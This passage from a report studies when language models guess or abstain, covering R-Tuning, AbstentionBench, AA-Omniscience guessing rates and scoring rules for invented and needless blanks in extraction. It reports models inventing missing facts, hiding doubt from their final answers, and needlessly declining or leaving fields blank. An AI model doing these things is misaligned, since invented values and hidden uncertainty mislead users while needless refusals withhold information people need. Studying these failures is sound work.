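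R-Tuning sharply reduced the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and most of the loss seems to have come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the "I don't know" labels. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. A model trained to imitate correct answers, without any "I don't know" labels, solved only 16.3% and got the rest wrong, perhaps because fine-tuning taught it to answer without working through the problem. Since the fine-tuned model would have got most problems wrong, declining was usually the right decision. The model trained with the three-way reward avoided this loss and solved 84.6%.

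### Reasoning models and missing information

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often learn from maths and programming tasks with right-or-wrong rewards. If those rewards encourage guessing, these models should be worse at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A model could pass by declining, asking for the weight or pointing out that it was missing.

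On average, two reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of the questions that called for it than the ordinary models from which developers had made them. They were also worse at abstaining in maths and science, the subjects in which they had received extra training.

For some of those questions, Kirichenko and colleagues took a problem with a known answer and deleted everything before its final sentence, so the facts needed to solve it were gone. This is close to deleting a row from a table. The models often made up the missing facts and then gave a definite answer. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final reply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reached a similar conclusion about unsolvable problems:

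 its 2025 experiments indicated that reasoning models recognise internally whether a problem has a solution, but often fail to say when it doesn't.

More reasoning did not reliably make models abstain more often. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one model reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it got more answerable questions right but abstained equally or less often. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Model size also had little effect on abstention, at least among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

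Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of one model, Tülu 3, saved after successive stages of training. Abstention fell after the stage that used right-or-wrong rewards, as the grading argument predicts. But on questions with missing context, it had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate example answers, so rewards are only part of the explanation. The researchers suggest that the examples included few questions of this kind, which may have left the model with too few examples of how to respond when information is missing.

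A prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models do so, without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The automatic judge agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't give the right answer:

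guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The company calls this the hallucination rate. In October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All of these models except Command A+ are reasoning models, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model guess.

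A high guessing rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out the questions the model gets right. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test. To compare models properly, we also need the net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply roughly these results, shown next to those of Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in the October ranking:

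| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Claude Fable 5.1 does better under ordinary grading, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the higher net score. The two would tie if each error subtracted about half a point. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable, while Carbon would be the better choice for filling a database that nobody checks.

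Kalai and colleagues worried that a few specialised tests would have little influence while the main rankings still rewarded guessing. One main ranking, Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, now includes AA-Omniscience among its nine tests, according to the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A model can now rise in that ranking by guessing less, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains partly to lower hallucination.

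OpenAI's models have also improved. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis later removed questions that had become too easy, so the 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that guessing has increased again. The test also asks models to answer from memory, and a model that declines an obscure question may still fill a gap in a table, as Usman's results with different formats suggest.

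### Checking the evidence for each slot

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change what it has to write before it fills a slot. Sethi and colleagues' status line made a model report whether a lookup had worked before it gave the result. A stricter version would ask for evidence:

1. The model copies the words or table cells that support a value, or reports that it found none.
2. A program searches the source for the copied text.
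3. If the text is there, the model writes the value.
4. If not, the program enters null and records the reason.

A program can detect an invented quotation by searching the source for it, whereas the word "mixed" alone doesn't show whether the model has read any replies. Asking for the quotation first also means that the model hasn't yet given a value that the quotation would have to support.

A real quotation can still be poor evidence. For Frank Lino's occupation, a model could quote "FBI surveillance photo" and then write "criminal defense attorney". The search would find the quotation, so a person or a second model would have to judge whether the caption supports the occupation. An exact search can also miss good evidence if the model changes a word or the source is a badly scanned page. Neither Usman nor Sethi and colleagues tested a required quotation, so it isn't clear how often these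 problems would occur.

Recording why a field is blank is useful because different gaps need different responses. If a death date is missing because the source doesn't state it, someone could look elsewhere. If the page is unreadable, they could scan it again, and if a lookup failed, they could repeat it. If the person is alive, there is no date to find. Usman similarly recommends that a model that can't complete a form return a status and a reason that software can read.

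Software also needs to distinguish an explicit null, which shows that the model reached a field and left it empty, from a missing field, which may only mean that the model ran out of space. The February benchmark *ExtractBench* therefore treats values, explicit nulls and missing fields as three separate states. If the source has a value but the field is missing from the output, the benchmark counts an omission rather than a hallucination. Its main results combine these errors with others, so they don't show how often the models filled gaps.

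### Counting blanks in a record

Lino's infobox can serve as a small test. A form with slots for his name, birth date, birthplace and occupation would have one gap. Here are the entries that three imaginary programs might make:

| Slot | Correct entry | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Frank Lino | Frank Lino | Frank Lino | Frank Lino |
| Birth date | October 30, 1938 | October 30, 1938 | October 30, 1938 | null |
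| Birthplace | Gravesend, Brooklyn | Gravesend, Brooklyn | Gravesend, Brooklyn | Gravesend, Brooklyn |
| Occupation | null | criminal defense attorney | null | null |

We can then count each kind of result separately:

| Result | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right values | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Invented values | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct blanks | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Needless blanks | 0 | 0 | 1 |

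If a test scored only the three slots with known values, programs A and B would both get 100%. If it counted matching entries in all four slots, A and C would tie at 75%, although A invented an occupation and C left out a birth date. A wrong birth date would belong in a separate category, since the source contains the right one.

For a larger test, the two most useful rates are

invention rate = invented values / gaps

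needless-blank rate = needless blanks / slots whose value is in the source

These rates need separate denominators because gaps may be rare. Suppose 100 records have 20 slots each, and only 50 of the 2,000 slots are gaps. A program that copies every available value and fills every gap gets 97.5% of the slots right, but its invention rate is 100%. Both rates are necessary because a program that writes null everywhere has an invention rate of zero, even though it omits every available value.

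### What caution costs

A needless blank can be as harmful as an invented value. If a patient's record mentions a prawn allergy and the summary leaves the allergy field empty, a doctor may assume the patient has none. Kalai and colleagues' rule gives every blank zero points, so it doesn't distinguish this mistake from a correct blank. A test that uses medical records should subtract points for needless blanks too, and perhaps more for a missing allergy than for a missing occupation.

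In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, models seldom declined questions they should have answered. Stronger rewards for declining could make such refusals more common, as the last step in Wei and colleagues' experiment shows. Caution can also damage the writing. The stricter setting of Tian and colleagues' null token removed more unsupported words but left more sentences broken.

A correct refusal can also stop other software from working, a problem Usman calls the "refusal tax". Enforcing the form doesn't always help. *ExtractBench* tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 documents, and the share of valid forms fell from 51% to 37% when the companies' own software enforced the schema, partly because the software rejected some schemas outright. The paper also suggests that enforcement prevents a model from skipping a difficult section when it is running out of space.

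Evidence checks make forms longer, which could lead models to produce more invalid ones. None of the six models produced a valid form for company financial reports, whose schema had 369 fields. Adding a quotation and a reason for each field would bring the total to 1,107. Newer models may handle long forms better. A developer could also split the form into several requests, or ask for evidence only where an invented value would do the most harm, such as the dose of a drug.
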